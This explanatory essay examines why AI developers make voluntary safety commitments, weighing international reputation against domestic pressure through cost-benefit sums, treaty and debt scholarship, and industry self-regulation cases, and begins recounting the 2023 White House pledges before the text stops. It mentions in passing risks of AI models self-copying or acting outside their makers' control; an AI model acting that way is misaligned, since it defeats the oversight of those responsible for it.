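# Which AI safety commitments developers adopt, and how much international reputation matters

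## What a safety commitment is, and who judges a company by it

An AI safety commitment is a company's public promise to do, publish or refrain from something so that its AI models cause less harm. These harms include fraud, help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and models acting outside their makers' control. Since 2023, the leading developers (companies that train advanced general-purpose AI models) have made dozens of these promises. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI have all made some. They typically promise to test their frontier models (those at or near the highest capability at the time) for dangerous abilities and to act on what they find.

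In 2023 no law in the United States, where most of these companies have their headquarters, required any of this. One possible reason they made promises anyway is international reputation. When a company sells in dozens of countries, foreign governments and customers form expectations from its past conduct and act on them, and a promise might protect that reputation. Another possible reason is domestic pressure, the rewards and threats that come from a company's own government, customers, staff and voters, which can push towards more safety or less. Both can lead a company to sign the same commitment, so telling them apart requires looking closely at what kind of promise it is and who its audience was.

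### Three kinds of promise

Some safety commitments are a company's own policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These documents are generally called frontier safety frameworks. Each lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. The company writes the framework, decides whether it has followed it, and can later rewrite it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance schemes, rates accountability under such arrangements as failing, largely for that reason.

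In a joint pledge, several companies make the same commitment to an outside party, such as a government. Companies made one to the White House in July 2023 and another to the governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. No signatory can change the wording alone, and a government that hosted the signing has some reason to complain if a company abandons the pledge, though it cannot fine the company for doing so. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* is about as critical of these pledges as it is of commitments companies make alone, because the companies still interpret the pledges and judge their own compliance.

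Some voluntary codes help a company comply with a law. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which gives developers that sign it a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that refuse to sign have the same duties but must show compliance some other way. A company may therefore sign to save legal work, so signing the code reveals less about reputation than signing a pledge unconnected to any law.

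A voluntary commitment that demands little when a company signs it can also create legal obligations later. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the policy analyst Wildeford compares such commitments to early aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices became the basis of federal rules. He adds that courts deciding a negligence case often ask what similar companies normally do, so a practice that enough developers adopt voluntarily can become a standard used in lawsuits against careless developers.

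### The audiences

A promise is valuable to a company only if it changes how people who matter to the company behave. Each group of such people is an audience, and different audiences can offer the company different things.

| Audience | What it can give | What it can take away |
|---|---|---|
| Home government | Contracts, lighter rules, diplomatic backing | Contracts, permissions, legal peace |
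| Foreign governments | Licences, public contracts, a say in the rules | Market access, money through fines |
| Customers | Sales, long contracts | Sales, or easy terms on them |
| Staff | Scarce skills, loyalty | Their labour, and their silence |
| Investors and insurers | Capital, cover against losses | Both, or a low price for them |
| The public | Trust, tolerance of new products | Trust, and with it political support |

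Most of the published evidence on which audiences companies have in mind comes from one narrow source, the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct and a 39-item questionnaire. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, publishes the answers. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, interviewed people at 11 of the first 19 organisations to answer, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Some interviewees had written for international bodies and wanted recognition as leaders in responsible AI. Others had written for ministries and regulators and hoped to influence legislation. Companies that sell to other companies wrote for their clients' procurement staff, and a further group wrote for consumers, shareholders and students looking for jobs. Many also valued the exercise because it got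 departments within the company to coordinate.

People inside these companies acknowledge that international reputation is a motive, but it is unclear how strong a motive it is. Seven of the 11 companies were Japanese, the interviewees had drafted the answers but had not necessarily made the decision to take part, and the researchers don't report how many named each audience.

Audiences can also want conflicting things from a company, and one audience's reaction can prompt another's. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow every lawful use of it, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public that October, it warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts ruled,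 and could lead customers to delay or drop purchases (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The government's anger might therefore lose the company business with buyers who had no quarrel with it. Anthropic disclosed this as a possibility and did not measure a loss, and companies going public commonly list a sprawling set of risks, as an expert on share offerings told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

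Investors and insurers may be natural judges of a risky business. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) argues that insurance premiums, audits, purchasing standards and investors' checks could all reward careful developers. Insurance is a weaker incentive for the most extreme risks, though. Nolan also reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

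### The decision as a sum

A leader deciding whether to make a promise can set it out like this. Adopt if

F + R − C − D − qB > 0

where

- F is the expected loss abroad that the promise averts: what the company stands to lose there (its cross-border exposure) times the cut in the chance of losing it;
- R is the gain with staff and customers;
- C is the cost of keeping the promise;
- D is the expected retaliation at home;
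- q is the chance of being caught in a breach, and B the extra penalty for having broken a promise, over and above whatever the conduct itself would have cost.

In this invented example, company A has $6 billion at stake abroad and company B has $500 million. A strict promise lowers each company's chance of losing that money by 3 percentage points, so F is $180 million for company A and $15 million for company B. The other terms are the same for both.

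| Case (invented figures) | F | R | C | D | qB | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, strict promise | 180 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | +100 |
| Company B, strict promise | 15 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 | −65 |
| Company A, strict promise, hostile home government | 180 | 20 | 60 | 200 | 20 | −80 |
| Company B, vague promise | 15 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 2 | +8 |
| Company A, vague promise | 180 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 2 | +173 |

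With these numbers, a strict promise becomes worthwhile at a foreign stake of about 2,700. Company A's foreign stake is more than twice that, but it still refuses to make the promise once expected retaliation at home exceeds 120.

The terms are less fixed than they look in the table. D falls below zero when the home government wants the promise and would punish a refusal. A company may also adopt a voluntary promise to make a binding law less likely or milder, which is called pre-emption by self-regulation. If that law would be a domestic one, the benefit is subtracted from D. C depends on what rivals do. Wildeford describes a prisoner's dilemma in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each falls behind its rivals if it is careful alone. Anthropic's position in late 2026 fits this, at least as the blogger thezvi reads it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The company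 would admit embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to that of an employee) whatever others did, but would slow development only if the whole industry did too.

This calculation leaves out conviction. Some leaders may keep a promise because they think breaking it would get people killed. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) analysed why Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI do safety research. They considered reputation, regulation and usefulness to the product, but left out the companies' values because nobody could tell how those would translate into decisions. They noted, however, that concern about large-scale AI risk had helped motivate the founding of all three. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a legal duty to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the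 people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose.

### Why weak promises collect signatures

Company B would never sign the strict version of the promise, but it gains 8 from signing the vague one. Company A, which would have signed the strict version, gains 73 more from signing the vague one. If the companies can negotiate the text, both will want the vague version. In general, weak promises attract the most signatures, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence that a promise is demanding.

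This relies on the audience giving a vague promise as much credit as a strict one. Company B gains so little that it would not make a vague promise if foreign governments, staff and customers gave it less than about three-quarters of the credit they give a strict one. The Hiroshima questionnaire suggests that audiences often can't tell the two apart. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, read all 24 submissions made by late 2025. The submissions ran from 9 to 60 pages, most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned, and few contained figures that an outsider could check. A company with better practices than its peers would struggle to get credit for them. Bogen and colleagues suspect that companies with gaps to hide may prefer this, and when Ema and colleagues showed participants a sample ranking of the reports, some objected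 strongly.

The interviews by Ema and colleagues also directly support the lesson, since some respondents thought the loose definition of "advanced AI systems" had let more kinds of company take part. But the results of the questionnaire are a reason not to push the point too far. It was about as undemanding as a public promise gets, yet fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design it sent in answers. About half the people Bogen and colleagues surveyed had heard of it but didn't know it in detail. An undemanding promise that nobody is watching has a small C, a small F and a small R.

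### What makes a promise believable

A company that signs a safety commitment may not keep it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores 16 companies on their conduct under the same pledges, with results ranging from 13.3% to 83.3%.

The same calculation can be extended to a company that signs and then ignores its promise. It saves C, but its chance of being caught rises from q to q′, so keeping the promise is better for it only if (q′ − q)B is larger than C. Suppose, still with invented figures, that B is 400, so company A's qB of 20 means that even an honest signatory has a 5% chance of publicly failing to keep its promise. Company A then does better by cheating unless outsiders would catch a cheat more than 20% of the time. They would have to catch cheats more than 45% of the time to deter a company with the same stakes from signing a promise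 it didn't intend to keep.

A promise that passes that higher bar is a costly signal, an act that persuades because it would be too costly for a company that did not mean it. The idea comes from the study of how states convince each other. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied it to AI and distinguishes four mechanisms. A company ties its hands when it makes a public commitment, for instance to test its models, and will look bad if it backs down; this works through B. It sinks costs when it pays up front, say for testing facilities. It takes on instalment costs when it commits to ongoing spending, such as on continuing verification that lets outsiders check whether it keeps its promise. Its costs are reducible when it pays now but may earn the money back, as when it invests in models whose workings people can interpret.

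Most safety commitments are attempts at tying hands, so their credibility depends on q′ and B, and there are reasons to expect both to be low. The OECD's staff check that a Hiroshima submission is complete and that its links work, but according to *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* they do not verify its substance. As for B, *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a state that promises not to exploit an overwhelming lead in AI. It concludes that breaking the promise would probably damage the state's reputation too little to make the promise credible, because the gains from breaking it could be enormous. The paper is about governments, but by extrapolation a company close to a decisive commercial lead is in a milder version of the same position. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026), a formal model, implies that public commitments work better than conspicuous spending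 when the penalty for backing down is large enough, and that spending works better when it is not. Applied to companies, this would mean that where nobody punishes a broken promise, money already spent on outside testing should reassure people more than another statement.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) questions the focus on explicit promises, because AI work is complex enough that outsiders may struggle to assess a commitment's credibility. The paper suggests that they could also judge an organisation by other signals, both those it gives off in its ordinary business and those it sends deliberately, such as agreeing to audits.

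### What executives have told researchers

Asking executives at frontier developers how they weigh these trade-offs would help a great deal. Nobody seems to have published a survey or experiment that does this, although one could exist that attracted little notice, and the companies may have polled their own leaders privately.

The closest experiment concerns companies that buy AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, randomly showed more than a thousand US managers information about different kinds of actual or proposed AI regulation. Their Brookings summary, *How does information about AI regulation affect managers’ choices?*, reports that all four kinds of information raised the importance managers attached to safety and lowered the number of business processes in which they meant to adopt AI. The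 trade-off was sharper in smaller firms. So managers respond to the prospect of rules, and they see a trade-off between safety and adopting AI. But they were reporting intentions about products they would use rather than build, and the experiment varied the information about regulation, not the company's reputation. A survey of 885 US executives and middle managers, described in Architecture and Governance's *U.S. Business Leaders Address AI Impact and Regulation Sentiments in Recent Survey*, also covers businesses in general.

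Without such evidence, nobody can quantify F, R or D. A company's decision to sign or refuse shows whether its leaders thought the total was above or below zero, but not which term decided the matter. Leaders explain their decisions in public, but to the same audiences they are trying to impress. A chief executive who credits a foreign summit for a new policy may be giving the real reason or trying to please the hosts.

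### Three tests

What remains is to watch conduct and ask which explanation it fits. Three tests are within reach of the public record.

The exposure test is whether companies with more to lose abroad promise more and keep more of what they promise. If foreign reputation matters, they should do both. If they only sign more, the more likely explanation is that the promises were easy to make. The results are hard to interpret because companies with large foreign sales also tend to be large, with compliance departments that lower C and well-known names that raise R. Foreign sales are also an imperfect measure of F, because a company may sell a lot abroad but risk little of it if foreign governments can't do without its products.

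The pressure test is whether companies keep their promises when their home government turns against those promises. In that case D rises sharply while F stays roughly the same, which is about as close to an experiment as this subject gets. If a company still keeps a promise, something substantial supported it, whether foreign exposure, staff or conviction. If the company drops the promise, the reason is less clear, because competition may have raised C in the same months.

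The timing test is whether companies make promises after foreign events, such as summits and deadlines in other countries' laws, or after domestic ones, such as a White House request or an accident at home. It is the easiest of the three tests to run and the easiest to misread. Wildeford counted new or updated safety documents from seven companies around the Paris summit. That timing may not show foreign influence, because a company that had settled its policy months earlier for domestic reasons would still have picked that week to publish it.

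## Before 2023: what other industries and states showed about reputation

Long before any AI developer signed a safety pledge, researchers had studied reputation in settings where promises are hard to enforce. Political scientists and lawyers asked why states keep treaties when there is no world police force. Management scholars asked whether companies that join voluntary environmental programmes behave any better. An AI developer that makes a promise to a foreign government resembles both these states and these companies in some ways.

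### Why keep a promise that nobody can enforce

One school of international lawyers assumes that states care only about their own interests, and tries to explain why they so often obey the law anyway. Andrew Guzman's book *How International Law Works* gives three reasons, which Thompson summarises as reciprocity (if we cheat, they will cheat too), retaliation (they will punish us) and reputation (nobody will want us as a partner). Guzman puts the most weight on reputation.

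Guzman (2006) argues in *Reputation and International Law* that a state with a good reputation can make believable promises, so it gets more in return for them. But a state's conduct changes its reputation only when it surprises people. Suppose observers think that a reliable state will keep a promise that requires a sacrifice of up to 100, and an unreliable one only up to 30 (the figures are invented). They learn nothing when a state keeps a promise that requires a sacrifice of 10, because either kind of state would keep it, or when it breaks one that would have required 150, because neither would. They learn which kind of state they are dealing with only when the sacrifice is between 30 and 100. In Guzman's example, Iceland and Lesotho could sign a treaty not to invade each other and keep it forever without improving their reputations.

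This reasoning applies fairly directly to AI. A developer that promises tests it would have run anyway should gain no reputation for running them. But Guzman assumes that observers know how burdensome compliance is. Outsiders rarely know how much a month's delay to a model hurts its developer, so they may well reward promises that, as in the Iceland and Lesotho example, only commit the developer to what it would have done anyway.

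### What happens to governments that don't repay

Government borrowing from foreigners is a good test of the theory because the stakes are financial and investors lend even though they can do little to enforce repayment. Tomz and Wright (2013) point out in *Empirical Research on Sovereign Debt and Default* that the doctrine of sovereign immunity limited lawsuits against governments for centuries, and that even now creditors can seize few government assets abroad.

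Tomz (2007) studied lending over several centuries and found that reputation guided both lending and repayment. He found surprisingly little evidence that borrowers repaid because creditors threatened military force, imposed trade sanctions or jointly denied credit to defaulters. Most of the studies that Tomz and Wright review also find that lenders charge past defaulters higher interest.

Recent data suggest that default reduces a borrower's access to credit gradually, rather than shutting it out of the market as economists long believed. Graf von Luckner and Horn (2025), in *Beyond Market Exclusion*, traced 54,881 loans and bonds that public borrowers in 120 poorer and emerging economies took from private foreign lenders between 1970 and 2020. About two-thirds of defaulters borrowed again from some private foreign lender within a year. The median gap was 9 months, compared with earlier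 estimates of three to seven years. But more than half of a defaulter's creditors never lent to it again. New credit fell by 53% on average and by around 90% in the fourth year, and recovery took more than a decade. The lenders who stayed were increasingly specialists in troubled borrowers.

A developer that breaks a safety promise might suffer in the same way. It would keep selling, but to fewer of the buyers who care about such promises, and the loss would be hard to find in any one year's accounts. But a lender who ignores a record of default loses its own money, whereas a customer who ignores a broken safety promise usually loses nothing, because the harm would mostly fall on other people. The evidence from debt therefore probably overstates how closely an AI company's customers will watch whether it keeps its promises.

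The economists Jeremy Bulow and Kenneth Rogoff raised a well-known theoretical objection to the idea that governments repay debt to protect their reputations. They argued that a government that can always invest abroad at the market rate, whatever its record, could default and save the repayments for bad years, so it wouldn't need to borrow again. *Reputation Spillover Across Relationships with Enduring and Transient Beliefs* (1997) explains that this objection holds when the debt is the only relationship at stake, and works out when damage to other relationships would give the government enough reason to repay. For a developer, the equivalent of saving abroad is having other buyers. If it can sell all its computing capacity at home, a foreign government's distrust does it little harm unless that distrust spreads.

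### How far a bad name spreads

Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, doubt that a state's reputation spreads very far from one agreement to others, and conclude that "Reputation matters, just not so much as some might like." They argue that the same state keeps some agreements much better than others because the burden of keeping each one changes for reasons particular to it. A recession makes a trade treaty harder to honour but may not affect a pesticide treaty. So when a state breaks an agreement, its partners have reason to worry only about agreements that are exposed to similar shocks and that the state values no more highly than the one it broke. Over time a state acquires several reputations. The United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations while it paid its NATO bills, and officials at each body planned around its record with them.

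If the same logic applies to companies, who receives a promise matters a lot. The European Union learns very little when a developer breaks a promise to a small country, because everyone knows the developer values the European market more. But the small country should be alarmed if the developer breaks a promise to the European Union. Downs and Jones call it disconcerting that reputation gives the most protection to the partners who need it least.

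New states are an exception, because they haven't had time to build separate records in different areas, so a single breach affects their reputation in all of them. If the same holds for companies, a young company such as OpenAI or Anthropic has more to lose from a broken safety promise than Google or Microsoft, whose customers have decades of experience with their other products.

Downs and Jones also separate reputation from coercion, which can look the same from outside. A government that has lost trust in a partner protects itself where another breach would hurt it, while one that wants to force a change of behaviour hits the partner where the partner is weakest. If a foreign ministry stops using a developer's models for sensitive work after the developer breaks a testing promise, that looks like lost trust. If it blocks the same developer's new data centre, it is more likely to be applying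 pressure, which may have little to do with the developer's reputation.

Guzman replied that several reputations can be stronger than one. If a state's reputation in trade depends only on its conduct in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more, so a state that wants future trade deals will be careful. It will be correspondingly careless in areas where it wants nothing. For AI, the effect of breaking a safety promise therefore depends largely on how buyers see the promise. Breaking it endangers sales if they see it as evidence about reliability and data protection, but not if they see it as unrelated to the product, like a company's statement about the rainforest.

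### Leaders who will not be there to pay

Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, objects to something more basic, which is that Guzman treats the state as one long-lived person. Governments take the decisions, and governments leave office. Suppose that breaking a treaty gains a government 50 now and costs the state 10 a year for twenty years. The state loses 200 and should comply. A government with two years left counts a loss of 20 and breaks the treaty. (These figures are invented too.)

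The damage to a country's reputation also depends on whom observers blame for a breach. If they blame the government of the day, an election can repair much of the damage. If they blame the country's constitution or its voters, the damage lasts, but the leader can do little to change the country's reputation, so it predicts conduct without causing it. Brewster adds that a breach may mean only that policy has changed. A newly elected Green government might be more likely to keep environmental treaties and less likely to keep a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules.

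Companies can have more reason than governments to consider the long-term value of a good reputation. A founder who controls a company may expect to run it for decades, and a listed company's share price can fall today because investors expect losses in ten years. But a chief executive who believes that the next two years will decide who wins the AI market has as short a time horizon as a government facing an election, and may sacrifice the company's reputation despite sincerely valuing it.

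Brewster also doubts that exclusion works when an agreement needs everyone to take part, because expelling the offender defeats the agreement's purpose. A safety pledge has this problem, since expelling a careless developer leaves its models just as dangerous. A government can at least deny that developer access to its own market while letting other companies in.

Her longer article, *Unpacking the State's Reputation* (2009), criticizes scholars for using reputation as an error term that makes their claims fit any outcome. It's easy to do the same with AI companies. If someone credits reputation whenever a developer keeps a pledge, and says that other pressures were stronger whenever it drops one, no conduct could prove them wrong. To make the claim testable, they would need to say beforehand which companies had the most to lose.

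All these arguments are about keeping promises rather than making them. Brewster distinguishes a reputation for compliance from a reputation as a good global citizen. A state that signs few agreements can have a perfect compliance record while other countries think badly of it. *Rational Choice, Reputation, and Human Rights Treaties*, a review of Guzman's book, concludes that his version of reputation is too narrow to explain why states join human rights treaties. Similarly, a developer that refuses a safety pledge has broken no promise, so if refusing hurts it, the harm comes through its standing as a good citizen. A developer that is proud of its record of keeping promises also has a reason to avoid strict pledges it might fail to meet.

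### Two tables at once

In a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam described the problem of facing two audiences. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts (Level I) but also needs the consent of people at home (Level II), such as a parliament, a party and powerful interest groups. The leader's "win-set" is the set of deals that the people at home would accept. Two leaders can agree only on a deal that is in both of their win-sets.

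A small win-set makes agreement harder to reach but is useful in bargaining, because a leader who can truthfully say "my parliament would never pass this" may get a better deal. Putnam also distinguishes voluntary defection, where a leader chooses to break a deal, from involuntary defection, where opposition at home stops the leader from carrying it out.

A chief executive can be in the same position. Suppose the strictness of a testing promise is rated from 0 to 10. Foreign regulators want at least 4, and the company's home government, investors and staff will together accept anything up to 7. The chief executive can sign anything from 4 to 7 and, if testing is expensive, will push for 4. Then the home government turns against safety rules and will tolerate no more than 3. No single honest text now satisfies both sides. The company can offend one side, sign different texts in different countries,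 or find wording that the foreign regulators read as a 4 and the home government reads as a 3. The last option is tempting, and it gives companies another reason to make the kind of vague promises that suited both companies in the previous section's invented example.

The chief executive can also tell the foreign regulators that the home government would never allow a 4, and ask them to settle for a 3. The claim will sometimes be true, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company that claims pressure from home is really constrained or just bargaining.

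The comparison between companies and states is inexact in some respects. No parliament ratifies a company's promise, and a company can defy its government or take it to court, which a diplomat can't do. Also, no rule settles who wins when a company's investors and staff disagree.

Putnam's game and Guzman's essay together imply that a company should suffer little harm abroad for dropping a promise if everyone can see that its home government is forcing it to, because the breach surprises nobody. Keeping the promise under the same pressure would be surprising, so it should benefit the company considerably abroad.

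Morse and Pratt (2019) used allegations of torture against Sweden and Israel to study how states accused of breaking a promise try to influence what people conclude from it. The accused state first denies the charge or calls the violation an accident. Then it plays down the seriousness of the violation or recommits to the rules, depending, in their theory, on how much the foreign audience matters compared with the domestic one. A company that makes new promises after an accident may be trying to influence opinion in the same way, so those promises are weak evidence of change until its conduct changes too.

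### What voluntary programmes did in other industries

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt. During the period covered by Andrew King and Michael Lenox's 2000 study, the programme had no outside inspectors and no real penalties.

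King and Lenox compared members with non-members from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-emissions figures that US law requires factories to report. Their data covered roughly 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 firms, and they adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. Members polluted more than comparable non-members. They also improved more slowly after the programme began, which is stronger evidence against it. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has trouble regulating itself without explicit sanctions. One possible reason they consider is that poor performers join to hide behind the group's good reputation.

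Like chemical companies, AI developers could all face distrust and new laws after an accident at one of them. Both industries also started with promises that carried no penalties. But King and Lenox could check the members' conduct because a law required every chemical plant, member or not, to publish comparable numbers every year. AI safety had nothing like that in 2023. The chemical case is also an imperfect comparison because firms joined the trade association for lobbying and other services, and Responsible Care came with membership. Joining is therefore weak evidence of what they thought of the programme.

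Foreign customers pushed companies harder in the case of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management published in 1996. To be certified, a firm must set up procedures for managing its effect on the environment and have an outside auditor check them. The standard doesn't limit how much the firm may pollute. In their 2006 article *Racing to the Bottom?*, Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski tracked adoption in 108 countries over seven years. Firms in a country adopted the standard more when it was already common in the countries that bought most of that country's exports.

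This is the best support among the four studies for the idea that exposure to foreign markets spreads voluntary rules. It also makes the idea more precise, because the effect depended on who the customers were. A developer with large sales in countries where buyers don't care about AI safety should feel no pressure there to adopt safety commitments. Foreign buyers probably have less leverage over AI developers than a carmaker has over its parts suppliers, because a carmaker can replace a supplier that lacks a certificate, while only a handful of companies sell the most capable AI models. Prakash and Potoski measured certificates by country, so their result can't show that any particular firm became cleaner. AI developers might likewise collect certificates because customers ask for them, without becoming safer.

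In the Climate Challenge programme, American electricity companies agreed with the US Department of Energy to reduce their greenhouse gas emissions voluntarily. In a 2010 article covering 1995 to 2000, Magali Delmas and Maria Montes-Sancho found that participants as a whole reduced their emissions no more than companies that stayed out. But companies that joined at the start tended to make real reductions, while those that joined later tended to take the credit and do little. The early joiners had faced more political pressure from their states and depended more on regulators.

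The order in which AI developers sign a pledge is therefore worth recording. If the pattern holds, the first signatories should keep more of their promises than companies that join once the pledge is famous. The early joiners behind this pattern faced domestic pressure, which makes it harder to credit foreign reputation. The comparison also calls for caution because governments may invite the biggest AI companies first, in which case early signatories would differ from late ones in size and resources as well as sincerity. Carbon dioxide emissions are also a single number that analysts can compare across companies and years, and nobody has an equivalent measure of how safely a company develops AI.

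*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019) reports experiments by Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz with American voters, environmental activists and government officials. The researchers described voluntary environmental programmes by companies and asked about government rules. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

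This is the best evidence for pre-emption by self-regulation, and it suggests why a company might want its rivals to sign, since an unsigned rival gives lawmakers a reason to act. It also means that a developer could gain from a pledge even if no one abroad heard of it. The size of the effect for AI is hard to guess. Participants were reacting to descriptions of programmes, without years of experience of whether companies kept their word, and people who fear a catastrophe may be harder to satisfy with a modest promise than people worried about emissions. The experiments also can't show that any company joined a programme to pre-empt regulation.

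### A model of promises in an AI race

The chemical companies had nobody to punish them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what might happen in an AI race if someone did punish developers.

Two developers race towards a goal that is 100 steps away. In each round a developer can play SAFE, which costs a little and moves it one step, or UNSAFE, which is free and in the main example moves it 1.5 steps. The first to arrive wins 10,000, and they share it if they arrive together. But a winner that ignored safety may suffer a disaster and lose everything. The table shows what each would earn per round on average. It leaves out the cost of safety and some income along the way because they are too small to matter here.

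| Chance of disaster | Both safe, each earns | Both unsafe, each earns | One unsafe against one safe, the unsafe one earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

A safe developer that races against an unsafe one earns almost nothing. At a 20% risk, both developers earn more if both are unsafe, and Han and colleagues count this as the best outcome. At 90%, a developer whose rival is safe earns much more by being safe too. But at 50%, each developer earns more by being unsafe whatever the other does, so they end up with 37.5 each when they could have had 50 each if both had been safe.

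The borders of this dilemma zone depend on the speed advantage, s, and the chance of disaster, p. Two unsafe developers earn (1 − p)s times what two safe ones earn, so the pair does better by being safe once p is above 1 − 1/s, or 33% when s is 1.5. But developers in the model copy whichever strategy is doing well, and safety can do worse even above that threshold. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival. A safe developer earns half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one, a total of ½. An unsafe developer earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Safety therefore earns more only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift into a race that is bad for both of them.

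Han and colleagues then let each developer offer, before the race, to commit to safety. The commitment takes effect only if both developers offer it. This creates five strategies.

| Strategy | Offers to commit? | What it does in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Committed and punishing | Yes | Safe if the rival commits too, otherwise unsafe; punishes a rival that cheats |
| Committed, not punishing | Yes | The same, but leaves the punishing to others |
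| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |
| Quietly safe | No | Always safe |

Developers can be punished only for breaking a promise, not for openly refusing to make one. In peer punishment, the cheated developer slows the cheat down but also slows itself. In one case Han and colleagues test, the cheat loses 1 unit of speed and the punisher loses 0.3, so a cheat moving at 1.5 steps a round slows to 0.5. In institutional punishment, an outside body slows the cheat without slowing its rival. They suggest the European Union or the United Nations for this role. The peer-punishment strategy then drops out because no developer needs it.

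Han and colleagues compare voluntary commitments with blanket sanctions, which punish every unsafe developer whether or not it made a promise. When the risk is low and punishment is strong and easy to impose, blanket sanctions suppress risk-taking that the model counts as beneficial. Voluntary commitments avoid this by leaving developers that made no promise unpunished. In the lower part of the dilemma zone, such as at a 60% risk, commitments also produce less unsafe behaviour than blanket sanctions at most strengths of punishment. From a risk of about 75% upwards, both work, and the commitment adds little. Commitments therefore beat regulation mainly when a regulator can't tell how risky the technology is, which Han and colleagues think is normal early on.

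The promise works in the dilemma zone because refusing to make it leaves a developer worse off. Committed developers are careful only with each other, and they cut corners too when they face a refuser. At a 50% risk, the refuser's payoff is therefore 37.5, while two committed developers get 50 each. Anthropic's offer to slow down if the whole industry does is conditional in the same way.

All this depends on effective punishment. When punishing lowers the punisher's payoff as much as the cheat's, cheats begin to survive, and Han and colleagues suggest damaging the offender's public reputation as a remedy. Milder sanctions by an institution also do less to resolve the dilemma zone. In the model, the victim or the institution always notices the cheating, but real outsiders often wouldn't.

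The argument against over-regulation comes from a model in which a disaster ruins only the developer that cut corners. At a 20% risk, two unsafe developers each gain 10 more per round than two safe ones, so an expected harm to everybody else of more than 20 per round would make the "beneficial" race harmful. Part of that gain arises because the model averages the prize over the length of the race, which makes finishing early valuable in itself. If advanced AI could injure people outside the company, the limit of acceptable risk should therefore be well below 33%.

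Han and colleagues point to a difference between AI and vaccines. A vaccine maker can't sell its product until a regulator approves it, so cutting corners may gain it nothing, but an AI developer can usually release its model without approval. Some other mechanism therefore has to punish developers who cut corners. Experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz suggest that it might never be created, because voters and officials who have heard a modest promise are less eager to create it.

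## 2023: the first pledges, made to the White House

In May 2023 President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and told them the industry was responsible for making its products safe. On 21 July executives from those four companies and from Amazon, Meta and the start-up Inflection AI joined Biden at the White House to announce eight voluntary commitments.

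Eight more companies signed on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple brought the total to 16 in July 2024. Cohere has its headquarters in Toronto and Stability AI in London, although that month the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) described the first 15 signatories as American. The other 14 signatories were making a promise to their own government.

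### What the companies promised

The July text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), limits any commitment that mentions particular models to those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", and names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models then at that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that this excluded every model no more capable than GPT-4. If "current" moves with time, a company that stayed slightly behind the leaders would never have to test anything under the pledge. The September text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best one. Without that change, several of the new signatories would have promised very little, because they weren't building frontier models.

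Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone who copies them has the model.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, partly with outside experts, for help with weapons and cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-copying and bias | Partly: a report can show that tests took place, but not how hard the testers tried |
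| 2. Sharing information | Join or set up a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing news of dangers with companies and governments | Membership, yes; what the members share, no |
| 3. Guarding weights | Limit access to unreleased weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats | Hardly, without access to the company |
| 4. Outside fault-finding | Offer bounties or prizes to people who report weaknesses | Yes |
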